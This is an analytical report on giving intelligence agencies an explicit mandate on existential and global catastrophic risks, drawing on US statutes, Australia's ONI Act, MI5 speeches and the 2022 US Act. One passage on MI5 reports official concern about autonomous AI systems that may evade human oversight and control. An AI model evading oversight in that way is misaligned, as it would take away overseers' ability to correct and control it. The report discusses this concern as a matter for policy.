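# Giving intelligence agencies an explicit mandate on existential and global catastrophic risks

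## Existential risk and how intelligence agencies receive their tasks

Intelligence agencies gather information, much of it secret, and turn it into judgements for a country's leaders. Their work depends mostly on the tasks set by laws, leaders and priority lists, and few of these laws and lists mention human extinction or a worldwide catastrophe. Some researchers therefore propose an explicit mandate, a formal text that names such risks as intelligence work and requires someone to do that work. Whether a mandate would change anything depends partly on which events it covers and how analysts come to work on a subject.

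### What the terms cover

US law defines both kinds of risk. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any event "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization", if the harm is "at the global scale". Congress wrote both definitions into the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act), which also ordered a federal assessment of these risks. The 2022 Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", a term that is broader than its name suggests. It includes anything that may cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", which, read literally, could include a long blackout across one country.

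Scholars usually use "existential" to cover more than extinction. *Global existential risks*, a 2023 brief from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, includes events that could "permanently limit humanity's development", a usage familiar from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told the UK Parliament that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies risks of "human extinction or civilisational collapse". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes a field, some two decades old, that studies extinction and global catastrophe together.

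Bostrom and Ord would classify a collapse from which the survivors never recover as existential. The US definition would not, since people would still be alive, although the collapse would plainly count as a global catastrophe. A mandate that used only the statutory term "existential" would therefore miss outcomes that many scholars rank alongside extinction, while one that used both terms would miss little. Including both is also more practical because, as Policy Horizons Canada concedes, the line between the two categories is clearer in theory than in practice. An analyst watching the first week of an epidemic cannot know on which side of that line it will end.

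### The usual risks, and who is behind them

There is no standard list of existential and global catastrophic risks, but the same ones recur: nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), advanced artificial intelligence, extreme climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND (2024), the US research organisation that carried out the federal assessment, examined those six. Other lists add gamma-ray bursts or attacks by a lone bioterrorist.

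Estimates of how likely these events are come mostly from expert opinion. *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community's radar*, a 2024 article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, collects several. An aggregate of expert estimates puts the chance of a nuclear war at around 1% a year, which compounds to about 50% by 2100. Biorisk experts gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a hundred million people by 2050. The article also reports that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill about five billion people within two years. The 1% covers nuclear wars of any size, so multiplying it by five billion does not give an expected death toll. The article also argues for intelligence work on these risks, which is a reason to treat its figures with caution. Critics such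 as the psychologist Steven Pinker hold that, apart from large-scale nuclear war, the familiar existential risks are too improbable or too distant to justify much spending.

Climate change is the most disputed entry. The Strategist's article cites studies that put the chance of a catastrophic climate event between 5% and 20%. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, reports that the federal assessment was much less alarming, finding that climate effects could devastate whole regions and still fall short of a global catastrophe. These views differ partly because people set different thresholds for catastrophe. One threshold the assessment discussed for a health catastrophe was the death of a quarter of the population, about two billion people worldwide, and almost nothing in the climate literature comes near it.

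The distinction between threats and hazards matters a good deal to intelligence agencies. A threat, such as a planned nuclear strike, comes from a state, group or person with some intention and some means, while a hazard, such as an asteroid, has no actor behind it. Several of the risks can take either form. A pandemic, for example, may start with a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an infection from a bat. CSER's list of risks reflects this overlap. One entry is "malicious or accidentally harmful use of artificial intelligence", and another covers the use of nuclear weapons on purpose, by miscalculation or by accident.

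Official documents do not consistently distinguish threats from hazards. Congress put asteroids and supervolcanoes under "threats", while disaster-risk bodies use "hazard" for nearly everything. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) selects ten hazards, including technological and social ones, from a catalogue of 302 that the council had drawn up with the United Nations. These ten could escalate worldwide where people and systems are exposed and vulnerable. The report treats climate change and artificial intelligence separately, as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. A mandate that refers only to "threats" could therefore lead to disputes over whether it covers natural hazards such as volcanoes.

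The vocabulary reflects a difference in the kind of evidence available. Actors conceal their intentions, and secret collection is one way to uncover them, whereas geologists can monitor a volcano openly. The risk from natural hazards is also steadier. In its October 2024 newsletter, RAND judged that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, but it expected no such growth in the risk from supervolcanoes or from asteroid and comet strikes.

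### Collection, assessment and warning

Collection means obtaining information from informants, intercepted communications, satellite images or published material. In all-source assessment, analysts combine this information with what is publicly known and judge what it means. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community and advises the president on intelligence. In Australia, the Office of National Intelligence (ONI) assesses intelligence for the government and coordinates the country's agencies.

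Warning means using assessment to tell leaders about a danger in time for them to act. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper published by the CIA's centre for the study of analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Davis (2003) distinguishes tactical from strategic warning. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident. Analysts look for evidence of who will strike, where, when and how, with the aim of preventing the attack or limiting its damage. Strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a danger, and aims to help leaders decide what to prepare for. It comes well before any sign of a particular incident and relies mostly on inference.

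Davis compares this to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can install lights, better locks and an alarm. The homeowner has to pay for them without knowing whether one ever will, and his family may laugh at him for it.

Work on existential risk would be largely strategic warning, since tactical warning of a pathogen already in circulation or a missile already in flight leaves little time to prepare. Davis writes that analysts sometimes have enough evidence to judge that an overlooked danger is likely. At other times they cannot usefully estimate the likelihood but study the danger because the damage would be so great, as with a Soviet nuclear attack during the Cold War. He also advises agencies to put potential damage ahead of probability when choosing warning topics, which would push global catastrophes towards the top. His own suggestions were more conventional,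 though. He mainly proposed political collapse in countries such as Mexico or Pakistan and regional wars, with catastrophic terrorism and environmental or humanitarian disasters of global reach lower on the list.

Even a good warning may not lead to adequate preparation. On Davis's reading of the public record, analysts warned before September 2001 that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and officials believed them but did not take protective measures to match. Davis calls this an "inconvenient warning", one that leaders accept as a judgement but do not act on because they will not accept the political and economic consequences. Davis had been associated with the CIA since 1956, which is a reason for some caution about his view that its analysts had fulfilled their duty to warn, although he counts intelligence among the parts of government that failed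 to bring about better preparation.

### From a question to a report

Practitioners use an idealised model called the intelligence cycle to describe how a question leads to a report. Two staff members at a US Army college devised it in 1948. The hypothetical example below shows how it works.

Suppose a president asks, after a briefing on biotechnology, whether any foreign group could build a pathogen capable of causing a worldwide pandemic within five years. Officials first turn this into requirements, which are specific questions that policymakers ask intelligence agencies to answer. In this case, officials would ask which laboratories have the skills and equipment, which groups want such a weapon, and what the first visible sign would be that a group had begun building one.

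The requirement then competes with all the others for satellites, linguists and informants. Its chances depend heavily on the government's formal ranking of intelligence subjects, which in the United States is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). If the subject ranks high enough, collection begins. One agency searches intercepted messages for orders of unusual equipment, another tries to recruit someone who works in a suspect laboratory, and open-source staff read journals and job advertisements. Specialists decrypt, translate and sort what comes in.

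All-source analysts then take over, ideally working with biologists. They weigh the secret material against the public science, look for deception, and state how likely they think the danger is, how confident they are and what would change their minds. The report goes to the president, who may respond with a more specific question, and the cycle starts again. An Australian prime minister could put the same question to ONI and get an assessment by much the same route. The process is less orderly in practice, because collectors, analysts and the officials they serve talk to one another throughout.

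In the hypothetical case, the process began because a president happened to ask a question. A mandate would require some office to ask it, perhaps every year, whether or not the current president was interested. It could also help at the next stage by giving the subject a priority ranking that protects it in the competition for resources. It would have much less effect on the later stages. A mandate cannot place an informant inside a laboratory or settle what an ambiguous purchase order means, and a duty to report does not oblige the people who read the reports to act on them.

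Analysts can also identify topics themselves. Under the CIA's guidance, every analyst is a warning analyst, and Davis insists that intelligence professionals remain responsible for raising dangers that policymakers overlook. But he also recommends giving policymakers a large say in the topics while resources for strategic warning are scarce, because busy people pay more attention to a warning they helped to commission. He suggests that analysts ask their main clients which developments they fear most. The drawback for existential risks is that an official who has never worried about engineered pandemics will not name them.

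### The Cambridge policy series

The wider effort to get governments to study these risks as a group predates the proposal for intelligence agencies. In 2019 CSER published *Managing global catastrophic risks: Part 1 Understand*, the first report in a policy series for national governments. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Governments are failing to understand global catastrophic risks*, counts 59 options in the report. CSER groups them under five aims: better risk management, better decision-making about the future, a view of extreme risks as a whole, better futures analysis, and stronger scientific capability inside government.

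CSER's summary of the report does not mention intelligence agencies. It comes closest in recommending that governments understand risks "from domestic and foreign sources" and use futures analysis "to alert policy-makers to emerging issues". The second phrase fairly describes strategic warning, but a foresight unit or a science ministry could alert policy-makers just as well.

Recchia and Belfield (2019), in *Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss*, an article about the report, argue that governments built their defence forces against invasion and their domestic security agencies against terrorism, organised crime and espionage, so dangers from technology, biology and the environment fall outside the remit of both. They partly exempt defence establishments, which often have procedures for making decisions about extreme risks. Their good examples are Britain's national risk assessment,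 a parliamentary committee in Finland and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, none of which is an intelligence agency.

People with intelligence experience were involved in this work from early on. In 2019 CSER hosted Rumtin Sepasspour, then a foreign policy adviser in the Australian prime minister's office, for four months, and its staff discussed the new report with policymakers in Canberra, London and Washington. According to CSER's profile, *Rumtin Sepasspour*, he had also been an intelligence analyst in Australia's Department of Defence. He later wrote the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, which includes monitoring and warning protocols among its policies for managing these risks together.

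By 2024 the idea had been applied specifically to intelligence agencies. The Strategist article argued that Australia's ten agencies should assess global catastrophic risk because their job is to "identify, analyse and warn". It proposed that the government could either amend the law governing ONI to name the subject, or have the independent review of the agencies then under way declare that the subject was already within their scope.

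## What makes a mandate explicit

The Strategist article's two proposals would have different effects. A declaration by the independent review would leave the agencies free to study catastrophic risk or continue ignoring it. ONI's statute does not mention catastrophic risk. Amending it could do more, but only if Parliament worded the amendment as an instruction. Either proposal should be judged by what its text requires and what happens if nobody complies.

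### Five parts

A complete mandate has five parts. This division is the report's own and does not come from any statute or agency manual.

- Authority: the agency may do the work.
- Duty: the agency must do the work.
- Rank: the work comes ahead of some other work.
- Means: the agency has staff and money for it.
- Accountability: a named official answers for the work, to a named person or body, by a set date.

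A text that names these risks is an explicit mandate only if it also gives an agency a duty to work on them. An explicit mandate can still be weak, because its strength depends on the duty's rank, the means provided and accountability.

US intelligence agencies get their authority from many laws and regulations. The most important, according to *About* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is Executive Order 12333, which sets principles for collecting, keeping and sharing intelligence. When their activities concern "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, agencies must follow procedures that the Attorney General has approved. This restriction matters because many of the laboratories that build advanced AI or handle dangerous pathogens are American. An order to assess the danger from AI would not in itself let an agency read an American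 company's email.

The DNI has a general duty to ensure that the president, department heads, military commanders and Congress receive timely and objective intelligence, but this duty does not specify any subject. Congress was more specific in 2004, when it told ODNI to make a person or body responsible for the quality of finished analysis, and to review reports in detail. ODNI now evaluates hundreds of reports from across the agencies, and an internal directive requires each agency to send it a status report every year. A comparable duty on existential risk would name an office and specify what it must produce.

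The DNI also sets priorities for collection and analysis. Priority matters even for subjects that are an established part of an agency's work. *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024), a press report republished by MCAC, an intelligence centre in Maryland, gives an example. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security agency, said that aggression from hostile states had forced "uncomfortable choices" about "finite" resources. Work on a catastrophe that has never happened would be even easier to postpone than counter-terrorism.

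Funding goes through a separate process, in which the DNI builds the yearly intelligence budget from the agencies' proposals. A subject that no agency proposes to fund will probably get nothing unless the DNI asks for it.

Agency heads must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of all their intelligence activities. This rule makes agencies more accountable for what they do than for what they fail to do, since an agency that has never studied supervolcanoes has no such activity to report. ODNI also notifies the committees of potential intelligence failures, but notice after the event cannot help if the failure leads to human extinction.

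### What an explicit mandate is not

Legal permission supplies authority and nothing else. Three other arrangements look more like a mandate than they are.

A mention in a published report is weaker than an explicit mandate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), has published *Global Trends* every four years since 1997. It is an unclassified study of how the world might change over the following 20 years. The DNI's office also coordinates an Annual Threat Assessment for Congress. A passage on engineered pandemics in either publication would show that analysts took the subject seriously at the time. It would not require anyone to collect more information, and the next edition could omit the subject without breaking any rule.

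A right to be consulted also falls short of an explicit mandate. Suppose a law requires a disaster agency to consult the DNI before it publishes an assessment of catastrophic risks. The disaster agency has the duty to produce the assessment, and the DNI could meet the consultation requirement by sending a few paragraphs from existing reports or replying that there is nothing to add. The requirement might still be useful if it showed the DNI's staff how little material they had on these risks.

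Assigning a mandate to a particular person can bring energy and access to a leader, but the arrangement depends on that person. Congress attached the Director of National Intelligence's duties to the office, so they pass to the next director. If a president asks a trusted adviser to take charge of extinction risk, the job passes to the adviser's successor only if a formal document assigns it to them. The adviser may also lack the power to direct intelligence collection or move money.

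### Three invented cases

Suppose Congress orders the DNI to assess the risk of human extinction without changing any intelligence priorities. The law names the subject and imposes a duty, so it is an explicit mandate. It would probably have little effect on collection. The agencies would keep their satellites and informants on the same targets, while a few analysts wrote the assessment from published science and existing secret material. If the law set a delivery date, members of Congress would receive a report and could ask why it lacked detail. A law that mentioned extinction only in a definition or preamble would impose no duty, so it would not be a mandate.

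Suppose a president signs a secret order that ranks extinction risk above every other intelligence subject, and the order lapses when the president leaves office. While it lasts, it is a much stronger mandate than the law. Agency heads have a duty to treat the subject as their top priority, and the president can dismiss them if they don't produce results. The DNI could probably move some staff from other work, but Congress would still have to approve any new money.

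A secret order can still be explicit, because the people who must obey it can read it. But it is hard for outside researchers to evaluate, since they cannot tell from the public record whether it exists.

The order's expiry date is a greater weakness. The hypothetical president's question about a pandemic pathogen covered the next five years, which is longer than one presidential term. An agency might spend most of a term recruiting an informant inside a suspect laboratory, then have no instruction to keep using him under the next president. Choosing between the order and the law means weighing the order's immediate effect against the law's better chance of lasting.

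Finally, suppose an agency head announces an interest in extinction risk but assigns no staff to it. The agency may already have authority, but the announcement adds no duty, rank, means or accountability. The announcement could still have some influence, since ambitious analysts notice what the agency head talks about. The next head could drop the subject without revoking anything.

### MI5 and autonomous AI

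*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), a speech given on 16 October 2025, resembles this last case. Most of it concerned terrorism and hostile states, but near the end McCallum said that MI5 also needed to "scope out the next frontier", meaning possible future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He stressed that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He said people would expect MI5, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency) and the AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) "to be thinking deeply, today" about what defending the country might require in future, and added, "We're on the case."

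He said nothing more about MI5's work on the problem and named no unit, staff, budget or deadline. He was more specific elsewhere in the speech, where he announced a new multi-agency centre for terrorism cases that involve adolescents or mental illness and said that MI5 had again had to expand its work against Iran. The contrast suggests that the work on autonomous AI was at an early stage, but it isn't proof, because the head of a secret service has good reasons not to list every team in public.

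The speech establishes very little on the five-part test. McCallum evidently believed that MI5 had the authority to consider autonomous AI, but he mentioned no instruction from ministers or Parliament to do so. He called AI "one last risk I can't ignore", which gives little indication of its rank.

Some accountability came later from Parliament. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's speech in a question about what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The question was scheduled for debate on 8 January 2026. A House of Lords Library briefing describes who was already working on loss of control. The AI Security Institute had one team on controlling AI systems and another on alignment, which means making systems act as people intend. A unit in the science ministry coordinated work on AI risks more widely. The briefing also quotes the speech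 but describes no programme at MI5 or GCHQ. The question was addressed to the government as a whole and depended on one peer's interest.

MI5's work became more concrete the following autumn, when McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre on 13 October 2026. The centre would produce all-source assessments that "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, a second-hand account of Politico Europe's reporting, adds that the centre would combine expertise from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would help departments avoid conflicting assessments, and the government would decide how to respond. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and state threats. It was also making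 technological threats, together with the protection of infrastructure and defence against "cognitive warfare", one of its main areas of work.

This gives AI a named unit and apparently a higher rank. It is less clear how far the centre will study systems that escape human control. UA.News lists terrorism, state threats and biological weapons among the centre's subjects. In LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, McCallum says that, of AI's possible misuses, he attaches "greatest weight" to its effect on biological weapons. He treats the alignment problem separately, as a risk "posed by AI itself", and says that it is getting serious attention, "including in MI5", but he does not say there that the new centre will work on it.

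LBC and UA.News report no budget, staff numbers or timetable for the centre's assessments, and they mention no law or ministerial order requiring MI5 to study loss of control. On the public evidence, MI5 has gone well beyond announcing an interest but has no published explicit mandate on existential risk, though a classified instruction may exist.

### The objection that a mandate is redundant

Critics of the proposal can argue that US law already covers existential and global catastrophic risks. Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2023) defines "national intelligence" as intelligence that pertains to more than one government agency, "as determined consistent with any guidance issued by the President". It must also involve threats to the United States, its people, property or interests; weapons of mass destruction; or "any other matter bearing on United States national or homeland ...". The wording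 was the same in February 2026.

Every existential risk would probably pass this test. An engineered pandemic could qualify under all three headings and would concern health, defence and homeland security officials. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation clearly bears on homeland security. So the dispute over whether "threats" include natural hazards matters much less here than it would in a narrowly worded mandate.

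The DNI's general duty to provide national intelligence strengthens the objection. If national intelligence covers extinction risks, Congress has arguably already required the DNI to provide intelligence on them. On that reading, naming extinction separately would add no new duty and might encourage agencies to neglect whatever Congress had not named.

But a definition permits work without requiring it. "Any other matter" covers foreign elections, counterfeit medicines and disputes over fishing grounds. No agency can study everything that fits, and the definition does not specify which matters the DNI should choose. A DNI could give the president timely, objective intelligence on other subjects for an entire term, produce nothing on extinction, and plausibly claim to have done the job. The definition also does not protect work on extinction when money is short, because every competing subject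 has the same legal status.

The definition covers intelligence from inside and outside the United States, but it does not determine how agencies may collect information. The restrictions on activities concerning US persons still apply.

Governments seem to have wanted more than a definition for other subjects. The text names weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism is plainly a threat to the American people, yet ODNI has run national centres for counterterrorism and for counterproliferation and biosecurity to bring together work across the agencies. A fair objection is that a biosecurity centre can study engineered pandemics without any law that mentions extinction. This objection is less persuasive for global catastrophic risk as a whole, because a biosecurity centre would have no obvious reason to compare a pathogen with a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI.

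The reply is therefore right about what the definition requires, but it does not prove that agencies neglect these risks in practice. That depends on what agencies do when no written mandate requires the work. The objectors would be right if agencies already kept standing requirements on these risks, assigned analysts to them every year and regularly sent assessments to leaders. The case for a mandate would be much stronger if such work began only when a president asked for it and stopped when the president lost interest.

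Congressional committees could learn a lot by asking how many analysts work on the subject, when they last produced an assessment, and who requested it. The answers need not expose an informant. Outsiders have more trouble finding this out because much of the relevant information is classified.

Even a clear increase in work after a new mandate would not prove that the mandate caused it. Governments tend to write mandates when they are already worried, and the worry alone might have produced the extra work. A better test is whether the work continues under a new leader or through several quiet years, and whether it lasts longer than work on comparable subjects without a mandate.

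MI5 created its new centre without any publicly known law on existential risk, which gives the objectors some support. But terrorists were already trying to use AI when McCallum announced the centre, so MI5 had a familiar reason to act. An agency has no such reason to study a danger that no adversary is exploiting.

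## Assigning the task by legislation

A later director general could close MI5's AI centre as easily as McCallum opened it. A statutory duty is harder to drop, because it binds an agency until the legislature changes it. Legislators can assign work on catastrophic risk by adding the subject to an agency's functions, ordering a recurring assessment, creating an office, or tying funding to the work. Australian writers have proposed adding the subject to an agency's functions, along with a version of the recurring assessment. The US Congress chose a recurring assessment in 2022. A bill before Congress would have given intelligence chiefs a part in the work, but the enacted version put homeland security and emergency management officials in charge.

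### Four methods, and how to comply without changing much

A public agency's functions are the jobs listed in its founding law. Adding catastrophic risk to the list settles whether the agency may spend money on the subject, and gives analysts something to cite if colleagues question their work on topics such as volcanoes. But it compels the agency to do very little, because lists of functions tend to be long and legislators seldom specify how much of each is enough. An agency with one desk on nuclear weapons and another on infectious disease could truthfully tell Parliament that it was already performing the new function.

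Congress can require an assessment at fixed intervals, and the people waiting for it will notice if it does not arrive. The U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* provision already does something similar, having required the DNI to write a strategy every four years since 2017. Congress could add one line to that provision requiring each edition to cover catastrophic risk. A reluctant DNI could then comply with one paragraph and change only the dates in later editions. Legislators can make this harder by requiring information that goes out of date, such as what the agencies have collected since the last edition, what they still cannot find out and which judgements have changed.

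Legislation that creates an office gives a few people a professional interest in the subject, which adding a line to an agency's list of functions does not. They will defend the office's budget and press other agencies for data. But the agency can still leave the top job vacant for a year, or staff the office with three people who lack access to the most sensitive reporting.

Congress has used this method for a subject that attracts ridicule. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, it told the defense secretary to work with the DNI to set up an office for unidentified anomalous phenomena, the current official term for UFOs. The Pentagon opened the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office in July 2022, and it was still operating in 2025. Embarrassment need not stop Congress from ordering intelligence work on an odd subject. The office did have an advantage, though, because military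 pilots were already reporting sightings, whereas there are no comparable reports of human extinction.

The Climate Security Advisory Council is closer in subject. Congress created it, initially for four years, in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal years 2018 to 2020 to bring intelligence analysts together with experts from the government's science agencies. Such a council can inform analysts, but it doesn't collect intelligence itself. The end date also removes much of the advantage of using a law, since Congress has to act again to keep the council going.

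Of the ways Congress can assign the task, funding is the hardest for agencies to ignore and the hardest for outsiders to see. Congress authorises intelligence spending through a separate act, usually every year. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-565*, on the bill for fiscal year 2021, most of the budget goes to classified programmes, so the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence put most of its explanations and directions in a classified annex. The schedule of authorised amounts was also secret, although the bill made it part of the law. The committee's text for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 barred the president from publishing the schedule, with a few exceptions.

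Legislators also give agencies directions that are not in the law itself. The House and Senate committees' explanation of the act for fiscal years 2018 to 2020, printed in the Congressional Record (2019), has one part on unclassified directions and another on how the annex applies. Agencies have good reason to follow such directions because the same committees will consider their next budget.

A line in the secret schedule could therefore pay for ten analysts to work on engineered pandemics without the public knowing. For the same reason, outsiders cannot rule out that such a line already exists. An agency could comply without adding staff by moving ten people who already study biological weapons under the new budget heading. The committees could catch this by also asking for the previous year's staffing. Congress can also withhold part of an office's budget until a report arrives, which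 ties the money to a deadline and discourages a token effort.

### Reading section 7 of the Australian Act

The Australian proposal, made in a 2024 article in The Strategist, used the mildest of these methods. It suggested that Parliament add the words "and global catastrophic risk that would threaten Australia's survival, security and prosperity" to section 7 of the law governing ONI.

The Strategist article described section 7 of the *Office of National Intelligence Act 2018* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018) as setting out ONI's duties. The section is headed "Functions of ONI" and has eleven paragraphs, two of which matter most here. Under paragraph (c), ONI analyses information on international matters "of political, strategic or economic significance to Australia", including their domestic aspects, and prepares assessments "in accordance with the Government's requirements". Paragraph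 (d) extends this to other significant matters, but only where the work would support another of ONI's functions or complement the work of the other agencies. This is the Act as Parliament passed it, a text the Federal Register of Legislation lists as superseded after 1 April 2022, but the Strategist article still found no mention of catastrophic risk in the law two years later.

ONI plainly has the authority already. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia and a foreign laboratory's work on dangerous pathogens are both international matters of strategic significance to Australia. An asteroid large enough to disrupt harvests worldwide would probably qualify too.

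The proposal does not specify where in section 7 the new words should go. The natural place is paragraph (c), straight after the reference to matters of significance to Australia. ONI's functions would then include analysing information on global catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone could show that a particular risk was "international". Natural hazards would clearly be covered, because the draft refers to "risk" rather than "threats". ONI's director-general must ensure the "proper, efficient and effective performance" of its functions, so the new words would create at least a weak duty.

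The duty would be weak because, under the second half of the paragraph, ONI prepares assessments in accordance with the government's requirements. If the government required nothing on catastrophic risk, which is when the amendment would matter most, ONI could keep a file of published papers on the subject, write no assessment and still comply with the law. A government that does want an assessment does not need the amendment, because section 22 already allows any minister or departmental secretary to request one to help with policies or plans, and the director-general must "endeavour to respond". Section 12 also allows the prime minister to direct how ONI performs its functions, though not what it concludes.

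The draft's wording is also a problem because, read strictly, it covers only risks that "would" threaten Australia's survival, security *and* prosperity. A lawyer could argue that this excludes a nuclear war confined to the northern hemisphere, which might wreck Australia's trade but leave most Australians alive. Replacing "would" with "could" and "and" with "or" would fix this. Parliament would also need to define global catastrophic risk, and could adapt the definition in the US law.

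The new words would not automatically give ONI more information either. Section 37 allows the director-general to demand information from other federal bodies, but only on international matters and their domestic aspects. For purely domestic records, such as those of accidents in Australian laboratories, ONI would depend on section 38, which lets those bodies share information if they choose. Parliament would also have to amend section 37 to require them to share such records.

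The addition was meant to stop the whole intelligence community from neglecting these risks in favour of short-term requirements. That would be difficult to achieve through section 7, which covers only ONI, one of the ten agencies. ONI leads the others, and its director-general can give their heads written directions. But an agency's own minister can override such a direction, and an agency head who ignores one faces no penalty. The Act also prevents ONI from ordering another agency to carry out an operation or telling it how to allocate resources when it does. ONI could not, for example, use its new function to make the Australian Secret Intelligence Service recruit a source in a foreign laboratory. Its main recourse would be to evaluate the agency and report its findings to the prime minister.

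The *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2025), which was under way when the article appeared, found much the same weakness. Heather Smith and Richard Maude reported "at times an imbalance" between what the government expects ONI to achieve and ONI's ability to get the other agencies to cooperate.

Parliament could pass a stronger amendment, almost as short, requiring ONI to assess global catastrophic risk every three years and give the result to the prime minister, whether or not the government has asked for it. If ONI issued the result as a "national assessment", existing law would require the director-general to consult the National Assessments Board, a statutory body that considers such assessments, and to tell every recipient about any disagreement they could not resolve. This would make it harder for ONI to circulate a bland document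 that nobody had argued over.

### The larger Australian proposals and the government's response

The Strategist article proposed a recurring assessment as a further step but did not include it in the draft amendment. ONI would lead a national assessment of the trends that could lead to a global catastrophe. An "extreme global threats mission" inside ONI would work across the ten agencies to collect data on these risks, analyse them and monitor them. ONI could also lead a working group of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

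None of this would need new legislation. The director-general already manages ONI and could set up a mission at any time. Section 13 permits cooperation with foreign authorities that the director-general has approved, although the prime minister can cancel an approval. The larger proposals are therefore easier to start than the amendment, but also easier to abandon. A future director-general could legally reduce the mission to one person.

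The proposal was more specific about the first topics. It called for early assessments of AI's effects on nuclear stability, AI-enabled cyber weapons, advanced autonomous weapons, engineered pathogens, and geomagnetic storm damage to critical infrastructure. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security agency, would watch for terrorists and other non-state groups using AI or biotechnology to cause mass harm. A secretive agency can clearly contribute on the topics that involve human actors, which are all of these except geomagnetic storms, so an ONI mission that began with them could probably show results fairly soon.

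The government published the review on 21 March 2025. Its executive summary does not mention global catastrophic or existential risk. The closest conclusion is that the agencies need a better capability for strategic warning, which could cover these risks or mean earlier notice of a regional war. The summary's emphasis on preparing for "a future crisis or conflict" suggests the second. Smith and Maude also recommended a small number of legislative changes to help agencies keep pace with technology and other developments.

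What the government accepted is harder to establish, because the prime minister kept its approach to the 67 individual recommendations classified, as Pearls and Irritations' *Spooks under the microscope* complained. The government did promise ONI A$44.6 million over four years to begin work on the main priorities, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Release 2024 Independent Intelligence Review*. In the Office of National Intelligence's *Release of the 2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), the agency's head named economic security, crisis warning and preparedness, and open-source intelligence as priorities. Nothing in the published priorities indicates that ministers took up the Strategist's proposals, though the new money for crisis warning could pay for some of the same work. Smith and Maude thought a review every five to seven years would be about right, so the next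 one may not come until around 2030.

In the same year, *Too Hot to Handle* (Barrie, Blackburn and colleagues, 2024) made a narrower proposal, calling for a Climate Threat Intelligence branch inside ONI. The report was written for the Australian Security Leaders Climate Group, which former military and intelligence leaders formed in 2021. Chris Barrie once headed Australia's defence force. The branch would give Parliament a declassified briefing every year, which is more public accountability than the Strategist's proposal includes.

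Their argument rested partly on a gap between two official assessments. ONI had assessed climate risks outside Australia, in a document the government never published, while the climate department assessed risks at home. According to Barrie and colleagues, the team working on the domestic assessment did not see ONI's work, so neither group was likely to spot how a failure abroad might spread into Australia. A branch in ONI could help with this, since paragraph (c) already covers the domestic side of international matters. But it would not address pandemics or AI, and it would tie intelligence work on catastrophe to the most politically contested risk on the list.

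The group also wanted an Australian Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act modelled on the American one, which it credited to the White House, although two senators introduced the bill. An Australian law that closely copied the enacted version would put Australia's emergency managers in charge and might not mention ONI.

### From the Senate bill to the 2022 Act

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (S. 4488). The bill directed the president to set up an interagency committee within 90 days, including senior representatives of the DNI and of the director of the National Intelligence Council, which produces *Global Trends*. With the committee's support, the president would send Congress a detailed assessment of catastrophic and existential risk. A Senate committee reported an amended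 version in December 2022 that kept both intelligence representatives and required a new assessment every ten years.

The version that became law on 23 December 2022 was quite different. The differences that matter most to intelligence agencies are these:

| | S. 4488, December 2022 version | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, supported by an interagency committee | The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
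| DNI and National Intelligence Council | Both represented on the committee | Neither named |
| Review of intelligence collection and early warning | Required in each report | Not required |
| Forecast of changes in the risk | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Classified annex to the report | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Who receives the report | Congress | Four committees, none of them an intelligence committee |

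Even the bill would have given the intelligence agencies only a modest mandate. The president would have had to assess the risks, and the intelligence chiefs' representatives would have sat alongside those of more than a dozen other departments and agencies. The review was the more valuable part, and would have covered the effectiveness of "intelligence collection, early warning and detection systems" for particular threats, "if any exist". Someone would have had to ask the agencies what they were collecting on engineered pathogens and tell Congress how useful it was, so there would have been a record if they were collecting very little.

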